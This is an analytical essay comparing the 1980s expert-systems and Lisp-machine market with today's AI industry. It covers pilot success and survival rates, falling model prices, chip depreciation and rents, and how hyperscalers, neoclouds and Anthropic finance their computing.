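All four rates are correct, so a sceptic can accurately quote the first and a software vendor the last. Even two people who both say "10 percent" may mean different things, because 10 deployments out of 100 ideas is also 10 percent.

The date of the count matters too. If 20 of the 40 pilots began last month, they have had no time to succeed, and the fairer rate is 10 out of the 20 older ones, or 50 percent. A technology that is spreading fast has many young pilots, so a count on a single date makes it look less successful than it is. Following all the pilots that began in the same quarter until the company has deployed or dropped each one avoids this problem.

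In *Small Tailored Expert Systems for Private Companies*, Rounds gives a real example from the machinery maker Ingersoll Rand. By February 1987 the company had briefed about 450 managers on expert systems, and it then trained about 65 employees the managers had picked. When Rounds interviewed its director of technology that April, staff had finished two programs and were working on about a dozen more. The two finished programs equal 0.4 percent of the number of managers briefed, 3 percent of the number of employees trained, or 14 percent of the programs started. Only the last figure is much use as a success rate, and it is a minimum because the unfinished programs might all have worked.

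Companies also used the word "operational" loosely. *Expert systems*, a market report from the research firm Ovum (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), found that as recently as mid-1987, banks' "operational" systems often turned out to be still on trial. A system can stay in that state for years. CabCon, a program that Nokia's engineers wrote to design cables, remained in limited, mostly experimental use from 1989 until 1996.

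### A third left after five years

The best evidence on what happened to expert systems after deployment comes from Gill (1995), *Early Expert-Systems*. Gill telephoned the owners of systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications and asked what had become of the systems by 1992. About a third were still thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. If the losses came at a steady rate, companies dropped about 20 percent of the remaining systems each year, and half were gone in a little over three years.

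The catalogue listed systems that companies had already presented as commercial applications, not pilots, so Gill's rate leaves out the many prototypes that never left the laboratory. In the company with 100 ideas, his rate would apply to the 10 deployments, and three or four of them would remain after five years. Comparing his two-thirds figure with a failure rate for pilots therefore mixes different stages of the process.

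More surprisingly, Gill found that the short-lived systems had mostly not failed on technical performance or economic goals. Instead, users had not accepted them, their developers had left, the handover from development to maintenance had gone badly, or the organisation's priorities had changed. These explanations may be biased, because people who helped build a system may prefer to blame a reorganisation. But a technical weakness can also become a managerial problem when a system has to be maintained, as DEC found with XCON.

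In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) followed eight Nokia systems, which they had helped to build, over a longer period. Two had clearly survived, one as a product of a separate company and the other as part of the documentation that Nokia shipped with its equipment. A third, a tool for designing radio circuits, survived only in its user interface. The researchers put question marks against two more, which had passed to other owners or customers, and the remaining three had ended. The survival rate is 25 percent counting only the two clear survivors, 38 percent if the third system is included, and 63 percent if the two doubtful ones are included as well.

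One of the three that ended, DXCON, had configured several hundred deliveries of telephone exchanges. Nokia stopped using it around 1997, when fixed-line exchanges became less important to its business. DXCON is a loss in a survival count, although it did its job until Nokia had much less need for it.

### Two hundred small systems and one large one

DEC and the chemical company DuPont were the usual success stories of the 1980s. DEC relied on a few big systems. According to Time, XCON came to configure almost every computer DEC sold. DuPont, by contrast, had 200 systems in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990.

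DuPont reached that number by teaching its own staff to build systems. From October 1985 it ran two-day courses in which employees who already used personal computers learned one of several cheap shells, then wrote programs for problems they knew. By April 1987 about 800 people had taken the course. A later study of 130 DuPont systems, which Nurminen and colleagues summarise, found that most were very small and built by one person. Counting systems makes DuPont's effort look far larger than DEC's, even though DEC's XCON alone had thousands of rules.

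DuPont's AI director, Ed Mahler, told Rounds that the return on investment was about 700 percent a year. This figure also depends on its denominator, which included only training because the company already had the computers and a site licence for the software. Suppose training an employee costs $1,000 and the resulting program saves $7,000 a year, a return of 700 percent. If writing the program also took $5,000 of the employee's time, the first-year return falls to about 117 percent. That is still excellent, but a company without DuPont's computers or skilled volunteers might not have come out ahead.

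Small successes seem to have been typical. The consultancy Butler Cox (1987) found only a few successful large applications but many small ones with real business benefits. Ovum found that 19 of 29 banks at the forefront of the technology had at least one system in operation in 1988. Because Ovum had looked for leaders, its result doesn't show how common such systems were among banks in general, and a survey of British organisations, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found very little use. A literature review, *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, found 440 systems in use, but it can't show what share of projects got that far, since companies seldom publish papers about the systems they gave up on.

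### Where the 95 percent came from

The figure that alarmed investors comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from an MIT Media Lab project. According to OODA Loop's *95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing*, the researchers interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and looked at 300 AI deployments that were publicly known. The report and its summaries use the same 5 percent figure for several different claims.

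| Claim | What is counted | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% get "zero return" | Organisations | Any return |
| 5% extract millions in value | Pilots integrated into a company's work | A very large gain |
| About 5% speed up revenue quickly | Pilots | Fast growth in sales |
| 5% have a tool in production | Organisations, including those that never tried one | Everyday use |

The claims cannot easily all be true. If each pilot had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a company with ten pilots would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one success. For only 5 percent of organisations to see any return, most would have to run just one pilot, or the successes would have to be concentrated in a few firms.

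The most useful figures are in the last row of the table, which comes from Rossman Partners' summary of the findings, *State of AI Report by MIT*. They cover enterprise-grade systems rather than general assistants such as ChatGPT. Sixty percent of organisations had evaluated an enterprise-grade system, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had one in production. If every organisation with a system in production had piloted it first, a quarter of those that ran a pilot went on to use the system. The other 80 percent of organisations had not run a pilot, so they cannot be counted as failed pilots. For ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, more than 80 percent of organisations had piloted them and about 40 percent had deployed them, which is nearly half of those that ran a pilot.

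The success rates for bought and self-built tools also show that the report used more than one definition of success. According to AI News' *MIT Report*, tools from specialised vendors succeeded about 67 percent of the time and tools that companies built themselves about 33 percent. Any average of these rates would be at least 33 percent, well above the headline 5 percent. Success here presumably means getting a tool into use, while the headline figure counts only tools with a visible effect on profit.

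That is a demanding test for a recent pilot. The report is dated July 2025, so a pilot that began that January had at most about six months to show up in the accounts. Some benefits may never appear there. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the phrase "no measurable P&L impact", which is a weaker claim than "zero return". If an assistant saves each of 1,000 employees half an hour a week, the company gains 500 hours a week, but its profit stays the same unless it sells more or spends less on staff. The 300 public deployments are also hard to judge by this test, because companies that announce a chatbot seldom publish its effect on profit.

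An essay in Fortune (2025) objected that traders had read the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, when it was about what companies were trying to do with AI and why they might not be succeeding. Remarks by Sam Altman had also unsettled the market at the time, so the report was probably not the only reason for the selling. The short version of the report's finding has persisted anyway. Senator, in an otherwise careful comparison with expert systems, repeats that 95 percent of generative pilots are failing without mentioning how the figure was reached.

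Much everyday use of AI also takes place outside any pilot. According to another Fortune article (2025) on the same MIT research, workers at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions. The workers at a given company could be only a handful of enthusiasts, but an employee who drafts every letter with a private account depends on AI more than a department with a stalled pilot does. Expert systems saw little such unofficial use before cheap shells for personal computers appeared, because workers were unlikely to supply their own $30,000 workstations.

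So the MIT report is weak evidence that AI pilots nearly always fail. It is better evidence that companies adopt general assistants fairly easily and have more trouble with systems that have to fit into their particular work.

### What 2026 adds

*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines AI systems that organisations abandoned. It combines cases from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents, with a survey of people who build AI. In the repository, 85 percent of the abandoned systems had already been deployed, and many had prompted concerns about harm such as discrimination. By contrast, the practitioners surveyed often described problems before deployment and more ordinary reasons for stopping, such as a shortage of resources.

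The difference probably reflects who can see a failure. A system usually has to be running before it can harm an outsider and appear in a public repository, whereas only people inside a company know about a prototype it quietly dropped. The study covers only abandoned systems, so the 85 percent doesn't measure how many systems survive.

There is stronger evidence of everyday use in banking. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Central Bank described banks and asset managers as increasingly using AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. The ECB worried that so many firms rely on the same few providers, which would matter little if the tools were still on trial. Some of these uses are decades old. Ovum's banks included Security Pacific in California, whose expert system for catching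 debit-card fraud saved $144,000 over one weekend in 1988. "AI" in banking also covers more than language models, so the ECB's description gives little evidence of how many chatbots or agents got past the pilot stage.

Spending may measure a company's dependence on AI better than surveys do, since few companies would pay Anthropic $1 million a year for a small trial. It also avoids the problem that managers may mean different things by "deployed", though it doesn't show whether a customer profits from what it buys.

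### Why companies drop systems that work

Several of the old causes persist with the new technology, including difficulty with integration. Senator gives the example of an airline reservation that several agents handle over several days. The agents share their work through a database, so an AI program that cannot read and update it is of little use. At Nokia, DXCON did use a database, but some operations took half an hour. The *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* describes early vendors trying to persuade managers to reorganise their central mainframe computing around AI. Today's models run on ordinary cloud services, but Rossman Partners still list brittle workflows and a poor fit with existing work among the failures in the MIT report.

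Upkeep has changed more. Nokia's engineers found it fairly easy to build a prototype that contained experienced designers' rules for radio circuits, but they could not keep the rules up to date. A company that rents a language model leaves much of that work to the model's developer, though it still has to maintain its own instructions, documents and connections to other software.

This makes staff turnover a continuing danger. A system that one person wrote in a month, like many of DuPont's, may become useless when that person changes jobs. The same can happen today with an agent that an employee builds over a weekend. There is little direct evidence on turnover in current projects, though *To Build or Not to Build?* mentions a lack of technical expertise in the case of an Italian algorithm for moving teachers between schools.

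In the 1980s it was often unclear who owned a system, because specialist departments built the systems while the central computing staff stayed uninvolved. Ovum thought the central staff were right to wait for proof. The recent study suggests that ownership is still unclear, since most of its participants knew of no set process for deciding whether to abandon an AI system. Without one, a pilot can drag on for a year because nobody has the authority to end it or to pay for its deployment.

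The cause most likely to have weakened is the narrowness of expert systems, which often handled only a small part of somebody's job. Senator points out that diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's time. If it takes a tenth of the week, even a perfect diagnostic program can free no more than that. A language model can also help the doctor write letters, summarise records and search for research, so the savings can add up. But companies can still choose the wrong tasks. According to AI News, the MIT researchers found the highest returns in back-office automation, while more than half of AI budgets went to sales and marketing.

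### Rates that would signal trouble

The systems Gill studied were disappearing while American AI vendors' sales were growing, partly because of newer techniques, so buyers can abandon most of their early systems while the market expands. A high failure rate among pilots is even less alarming, because companies run pilots to find out cheaply what doesn't work. If trials become cheaper and the company with 100 ideas runs 200 pilots instead of 40, its success rate may fall from 25 percent to 10 percent while its deployments double from 10 to 20.

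On this record, a new kind of software looks normal if about a quarter of pilots reach production and companies retire about a fifth of their deployed systems each year. The danger comes when new deployments no longer make up for the retirements. A company with 100 systems that retires 20 percent a year needs 20 new ones each year to stay at 100. If it adds only 10 each year, it will have 90 after one year and 82 after two, and will eventually level off at 50.

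If demand collapsed, companies would therefore start fewer pilots, deploy fewer systems and retire more existing ones without replacing them for several quarters. A rough threshold would be retiring a third of their systems each year. At that rate, half would be gone in under two years, much faster than in Gill's sample.

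## What falling computing costs do to the sellers

A seller's revenue can fall even while its customers deploy more systems every year, because each system may bring in less money. When the price falls, customers have to buy enough more to make up the difference. Whether they do depends on how much more of the product they can use. The makers of Lisp machines cut their prices steeply and found that almost everybody who could use one already had one.

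### How Symbolics lost its market

Customers spent about $200 million on Lisp machines in 1986, according to Phillips, and Symbolics took 58 percent of that. Its machine sales then fell by almost half in two years. The figures below come from *Symbolics, Inc.*, a 1998 MIT student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues.

| Symbolics, $ million | Fiscal 1986 | Fiscal 1987 | Fiscal 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
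| Products | 101.6 | 82.1 | 55.6 |
| Services | 12.6 | 21.6 | 25.5 |
| Total | 114.2 | 103.7 | 81.1 |

Symbolics' service revenue doubled, but this made up for less than a third of its lost product sales. A trade article reprinted in *Re: Symbolics stock* (Horton, 1988) put the company's fiscal 1987 loss at more than $25 million.

The price of a Symbolics machine had dropped from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. At the lower price the company had to sell three and a half times as many machines to take in the same money. But it had designed them for the few programmers who wrote advanced software in Lisp. By 1988 there were about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world, and Harvey Newquist, who edited a newsletter on the industry, thought they might outnumber the experienced Lisp programmers.

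Those programmers also had a cheaper option. In 1988 a Symbolics 3600-series machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000. A Sun workstation started at $14,000, ran Lisp well enough for development, and could also do other work. Sun won customers even though the best Lisp machines were still faster.

Phillips explains why this tends to happen to specialised hardware. General-purpose chips sell in much larger numbers, which pays for more research, and their performance doubles about every eighteen months. A specialised machine that starts out ten times as fast but is never improved loses its lead in five years. To keep that lead, its maker has to improve the machine just as quickly on a much smaller research budget.

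Cheap workstations, probably with help from the fall in government demand, can explain why four makers of Lisp machines left the market. Lisp Machine Incorporated filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, Xerox closed its Lisp business in 1989, Texas Instruments dropped its machines in 1991, and Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993. Graylin and colleagues put more of the blame on Symbolics itself. The company shipped one major product about a year late and another about two years late, many customers wanted its software but could not buy it without the machine, and it had depended on customers with money from the American missile-defence programme. These were real problems, but bad management at Symbolics can't explain why the other three companies left.

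### Thirteen times cheaper in a year

The price of AI is falling much faster than the price of Lisp machines did. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI how much it costs to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI prices fall as much in about six months as Symbolics's prices fell in six years.

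In the most striking example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Under eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. At the typical rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in eighteen months. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same research, reports that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year.

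Estimates of how fast prices fall depend a lot on the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one earlier estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems but 3.2-fold on a harder one. Roodman and Bye warn against treating their own numbers as exact. A reader of their post pointed out that AI companies have been making losses, so investors may be paying for part of the price cut.

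If a company earns $100 from some fixed ability, such as summarising contracts to a certain standard, and the price falls to a thirteenth of its level over the next year, the same sales will bring in less than $8.

| Growth in use over the year | Revenue after the fall |
|---|---|
| None | $8 |
| 5-fold | $38 |
| 13-fold | $100 |
| 20-fold | $154 |

Use has to rise 13-fold to keep revenue the same. But a law firm that already has all its contracts summarised won't order 13 times as many summaries just because they are cheaper.

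The seller's running costs fall too, but this doesn't reduce what it has already spent on training. Suppose it charges 10 cents for an answer that costs 6 cents to produce, and has spent $4 billion on training the model. It earns 4 cents an answer and must sell 100 billion answers to recover the training cost. If price and running cost both fall 13-fold, its profit margin is still 40 percent, but it must sell 1.3 trillion answers to recover the same $4 billion.

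A small, early example of this came in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that customers used 79 percent more paid tokens than in October, while the average price fell 39 percent. Total spending rose 8 percent, after rising 40 percent the month before. At the lower price, use had to grow 64 percent just to keep spending level, so most of the extra use only offset the price drop. The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so it doesn't measure the price of a given level of ability, and one month is too short to establish a trend.

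### Three months ahead of the free version

Open-weight models speed up the fall in prices. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it without having to recover the cost of training. Competition can then push the price down towards the cost of running the model.

A developer of closed models therefore has a limited time to charge a premium. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

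The lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. It has not shrunk steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Epoch AI, using a different index, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

At the early rate of decline in Roodman and Bye's data, the price of a new ability would have fallen 66 percent in the three months before an open-weight model matched it. So closed developers are already cutting prices, or undercutting one another, before the free version arrives.

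Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models are less of a threat than they seem, because closed models are also quickly becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. Lower prices should help closed developers keep their customers, but not necessarily their revenue, because a customer who stays at a thirteenth of the price pays a thirteenth as much for the same work.

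Customers also have less reason to pay extra for routine jobs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one index in September, at 60 percent of the price. It also found that either kind of model would do for coding tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in this result, but Raschka's figures also show a fairly small gap.

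### Selling harder work

Sellers can escape falling prices by selling something new. Suppose a software company pays $1 to have a model write a short piece of code, using 100,000 tokens at $10 per million. A year later, the price of the same piece has fallen 92 percent, to 8 cents. But the model's developer now has a stronger model that can build a whole feature by reading the existing code, writing the new part, running tests and fixing what fails. This job takes five million tokens at $20 per million, so the customer pays $100, which is a bargain if a programmer would have needed a day. The developer earns 100 times as much per job as it did a year earlier.

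This seems to be roughly what has happened so far. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models, says that customers save a great deal once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Anthropic probably could not have increased its sales as fast as it did in the third quarter of 2026 by selling last year's abilities at this year's prices.

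But developers have to train better models every few months to escape falling prices, and this is expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. A developer that stopped training better models would save some of this money, but within months it would be selling an ability that others were giving away.

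The escape also fails if customers run out of harder work they would pay for. Symbolics also kept making better machines, but its customers had found that a Sun was good enough and that a faster Lisp machine was no longer worth several times the price. For a language-model company, the equivalent would be customers who know a stronger model is available but stay with the cheap one.

### A chip over three years and over six

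The companies that own the chips have to earn back the large sum they paid up front. In its accounts, a company spreads a chip's price over the years it expects to use the chip, and this yearly cost is called depreciation. The company chooses the number of years, within accounting rules, and the choice has a large effect on profit.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, including its share of the server, and running it costs $5,000 a year in electricity, space and staff. The chip rents for $2.74 an hour and customers use it 70 percent of the time.

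| One chip, first year | Written off over three years | Written off over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent received | $16,800 | $16,800 |
| Running costs | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Depreciation | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Profit | $1,800 | $6,800 |
| Value left in the accounts after three years | $0 | $15,000 |

The owner receives the same cash in both columns, $11,800 after running costs, but reports almost four times the profit on the six-year schedule. If the chip turns out to be worthless after three years, the owner has to report a loss of $15,000, and the earlier reported profits will have been too high.

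Chips usually become obsolete before they wear out. Suppose a new chip does four times the work of an old one and rents for $10 an hour. A sensible customer would pay no more than $2.50 an hour for the old one. If the next generation does four times the work of the new chip for the same $10, the limit for the oldest chip falls to about 63 cents. Running costs in the example are 82 cents per rented hour, so the owner would do better to switch the oldest chip off, even though it still works.

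Whether the owner gets its money back depends on how quickly rents fall. The next table uses the same chip and varies only the yearly fall in rent. It assumes the owner switches the chip off after six years, or earlier if it starts to earn less than it costs to run.

| Yearly fall in rent | Cash received after running costs | Result on a $30,000 chip |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $32,000 over six years | Recovers its cost in the fifth year |
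| 30% | $22,600 over four years | Loses $7,400 |

### What chips rent for now

Rental prices in 2026 support the longer life. The $2.74 in the example is what customers were paying in mid-October for an hour on an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Providers were advertising a median of $3.53, so using the advertised price would have overestimated the chip's income by 29 percent. A company that bought H100s when they were introduced and wrote them off over three years would have had them on its books at zero by then, yet H100s were still bringing in money.

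EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that rents even rose for two older chips, the H100 and its successor, the H200, in the last full week of November. The newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, roughly three and a half times the H100's October price, though the two prices come from different measures.

An old chip can hold its price while the price of what it produces collapses, partly because much of that collapse comes from better models. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score fell about six times as fast as the cost of computing. When a more efficient model gets more answers out of the same chip, the chip's owner can charge less per answer and still earn as much as before.

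Scarcity also supports rents for older chips. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and a customer who can't get a B200 will rent an H100. Current rents are therefore a doubtful guide to what a chip will earn in the later years of a six-year schedule. Supply is growing quickly. Broadcom, which makes TPU chips with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, and the computing power it shipped doubled in three months. Newer chips also have better memory and faster connections, which agents need. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so an old chip may be further behind than its raw speed suggests. If supply caught up with demand, customers would probably give up the oldest chips first.

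### Which parts of the old story apply

Nvidia is better protected than Symbolics was, because it already sells the mainstream product and its chips have many possible users. The Lisp machines Symbolics sold were hard to connect to a customer's other computers, while Senator notes that today's AI hardware is part of the general computing infrastructure. If one AI company gives up its Nvidia chips, another can rent them the same day, or scientists can use them for simulations.

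A chip's owner can turn to other buyers if one customer fails, but those buyers would help much less if demand for AI as a whole fell, because simulations and similar work could fill only a small part of the data centres that companies are building. Nvidia's most visible competition, unlike Sun's, also comes from more specialised hardware. Customers who leave Nvidia for TPUs will be giving up some flexibility to run AI more cheaply.

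Hardware buyers face much the same risk as in the 1980s. Texas Instruments introduced a Lisp workstation for $40,000 in 1984. In March 1988 it announced one with about two and a half times the performance for $15,000 to $25,000. A company that had bought the first machine and was writing it off over six years still had a third of the price, about $13,000, in its accounts, only slightly less than the lowest price of the new machine.

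A cloud company that buys a million chips at shortage prices has far more to lose from falling computing costs than a laboratory with one outdated workstation. If rental prices then fall by 30 percent a year, the company will earn less from the chips and may still owe money on loans secured by them. Nvidia would already have been paid for those chips, but it would suffer later, when customers put off new orders because they could rent old chips for less than the cost of new ones.

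## Who supplies the money and what could make them stop

Advertisers on Google and Facebook, pension funds, chip makers and people who buy shares all pay for part of the AI build-out, as do the lenders behind a cloud company's chips. AI research in the early 1990s had far fewer backers, and the US Defense Department paid for about half of it or more.

### One main payer

The federal government spent $150 million a year on AI research between 1989 and 1994, about 75 percent of the American total, according to the *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*. About $125 million of that came from the Defense Department, which therefore funded a little over 60 percent of all the research counted. Businesses funded 15 to 20 percent, and foreign sources most of the rest.

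The count leaves out research that companies such as AT&T and IBM did for themselves, which the Commerce Department could not measure but guessed was worth $50–100 million a year. Adding that amount would lower Defense's share to between 42 and 50 percent. But the companies' research was mostly short-term and applied, so it could not easily have replaced federally funded university research.

A funder this large can damage a field for reasons that have little to do with the field itself. This was true of some of the cuts in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s the whole military budget was shrinking. Defense managers wanted results sooner, and basic research lost ground to applied work.

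Vendors were funded by venture capital and early sales, but they still depended on government money. The Defense Department was by far the largest user of AI in the world, and AI companies got about 75 percent of their research funding from the government. A vendor could lose both its research contracts and its best customer in a single round of budget cuts.

### Cash from older businesses

The largest source of money today is the hyperscalers' earnings from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud computing. They use these earnings for capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after running costs and capital spending.

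The spending figures below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and most of the cash-flow figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report results, three with negative free cash flow") (王, 2026). The totals are approximate because the companies define spending and cash flow slightly differently.

| $ billion | Capital spending, third quarter 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter 2026 | Planned capital spending, all of 2026 |
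|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | −26.1 | 720–740 |

Three of the four companies spent more than they took in. One-off payments explain part of Alphabet's shortfall, since it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and bought inventory for the TPU systems it sells. Microsoft had money left over, though the amount is slightly inflated because some outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. If it had spent the $50 billion it planned, it would still have had about $14 billion left.

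The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, even though the business was healthy (Amazon, 2026). Its operations brought in $168.3 billion over the twelve months, up from $130.7 billion, but its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, two and a half times the increase in cash from operations. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025.

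Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. If its cash from operations grew by another 29 percent, it would reach about $217 billion, slightly less than this year's planned spending. In a forecast cited by 王, the rating agency S&P expects six large companies (these four, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

None of the four is short of money. Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). It is also creating a class of shares that it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Because of that control, disappointed shareholders can sell their shares but can't outvote him to end the spending.

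This source's main weakness is its dependence on the older businesses. Google's advertising revenue fell short of market expectations in the third quarter. A recession that hit advertising and shopping would reduce the money for AI even if AI were selling well, much as shrinking military budgets reduced it in the 1990s.

### Bonds and promises to buy

Hyperscalers are also borrowing. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that they will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

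The Bank also puts hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. This total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. It will get chips, electricity and computing capacity in return, and it can resell some of the hardware, but it has promised to spend more than twice last year's revenue. An agency like DARPA could let a programme lapse when the contracts ran out, whereas a hyperscaler that decided to stop investing in AI would still owe its suppliers large payments for years, at its shareholders' expense.

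### Hyperion, step by step

A company can also have somebody else borrow for it. Meta did this for Hyperion, a campus of about two gigawatts that it is building in northeastern Louisiana.

1. Meta started the project as its only owner. In October 2025 it sold 80 percent to funds managed by Blue Owl, a private-credit firm, for about $2.5 billion.
2. The joint venture, called Beignet, raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. That is roughly 90 percent of the project's value.
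3. Meta will rent the campus from 2029 under five four-year leases in a row, ending in 2049, when the bonds mature. Beignet will pay the bondholders out of the rent.
4. Each time a lease comes up for renewal, Meta can give up some or all of the campus. The part it gives up then goes on sale, and Meta makes up the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum.

Beignet's bonds yield 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. The difference comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds, and Meta will pay it through the rent. In return, Meta keeps the future leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now, so it looks less indebted than it is.

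Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, cites an estimate that Beignet will have only $1.12 of cash for every $1 due in debt payments. If it repaid the $27 billion with interest in equal yearly instalments over the twenty years of leases, it would owe about $2.5 billion a year and have about $2.8 billion available. Its income could fall by about 11 percent before it ran short.

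But rent under a lease doesn't normally fall by 11 percent, because Meta either pays it or leaves. On the same schedule, Beignet would still owe about $20 billion in 2037, when Meta would have its second chance to leave. The next table assumes that the guaranteed minimum equals the remaining debt.

| Sale price of the campus in 2037 | Meta pays | Bondholders get | Bondholders get if Meta can't pay |
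|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| $12 billion | $8 billion | $20 billion | $12 billion |
| $5 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion |

The thin cushion therefore matters less than Meta's financial health. A bill of $8 billion would be about a quarter of the cash that Meta's operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, so Meta could easily cover one Hyperion. But Meta is most likely to leave when the world has too much computing capacity, which is also when the campus would sell for the least and any similar guarantees would fall due.

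S&P treats these bonds as dependent on Meta's credit. When it changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for Beignet and for Sopaipilla, a vehicle that raised about $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in El Paso. An investor who held bonds from Meta and both vehicles was relying on Meta for all three investments.

The bond manager PIMCO put about $18 billion into Hyperion's debt and $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data centre. By late October 2026 it had sold about half of each. It sold at a profit, so it was acting more from caution than from panic, but other investors had to take its place.

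### Borrowing to rent out chips

Neoclouds are younger companies that rent out AI chips and borrow heavily to buy them. They have no advertising business to fall back on. The best known is CoreWeave, whose lenders have included a Canadian pension manager and funds run by Blackstone and Carlyle. Ordinary savers are exposed too, since a Fidelity mutual fund held about $40 million of CoreWeave's bonds in August.

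Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Schmedders also points to a CoreWeave loan that runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract backing it. If such a contract ended in 2029 and the loan in 2031, CoreWeave would have to cover the last two years of payments by renting the chips to a new customer at the going rate for chips of that age.

Nvidia has reduced this risk by promising to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032. The promise protects lenders well if CoreWeave loses a customer to a rival, but less well if demand falls everywhere, because Nvidia would then have to rent chips it didn't need while its own sales were falling. Such promises also make it harder to tell how many people want the product. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, writes in the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that "circular financing is making intrinsic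 demand hard to gauge".

### Anthropic's $475 billion

Much of the computing capacity this money pays for is meant for a few model developers. They reserve it through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy capacity in future years, often with payment due whether or not they use it. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing, of which at least $389.9 billion will go to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. With chip leases, the total could reach $750 billion.

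Even the $475 billion is 44 times the $10.8 billion that customers had contracted to spend with Anthropic by the end of June.

The ratio is alarming but partly misleading, because a company can expect income from customers who haven't signed contracts, as a restaurant with a ten-year lease does. It is fairer to compare Anthropic's annual sales with the payments it must make that year. Its October run rate of $81 billion is about $11 billion more than the $69.8 billion due over twelve months, and that difference has to cover staff and all other expenses.

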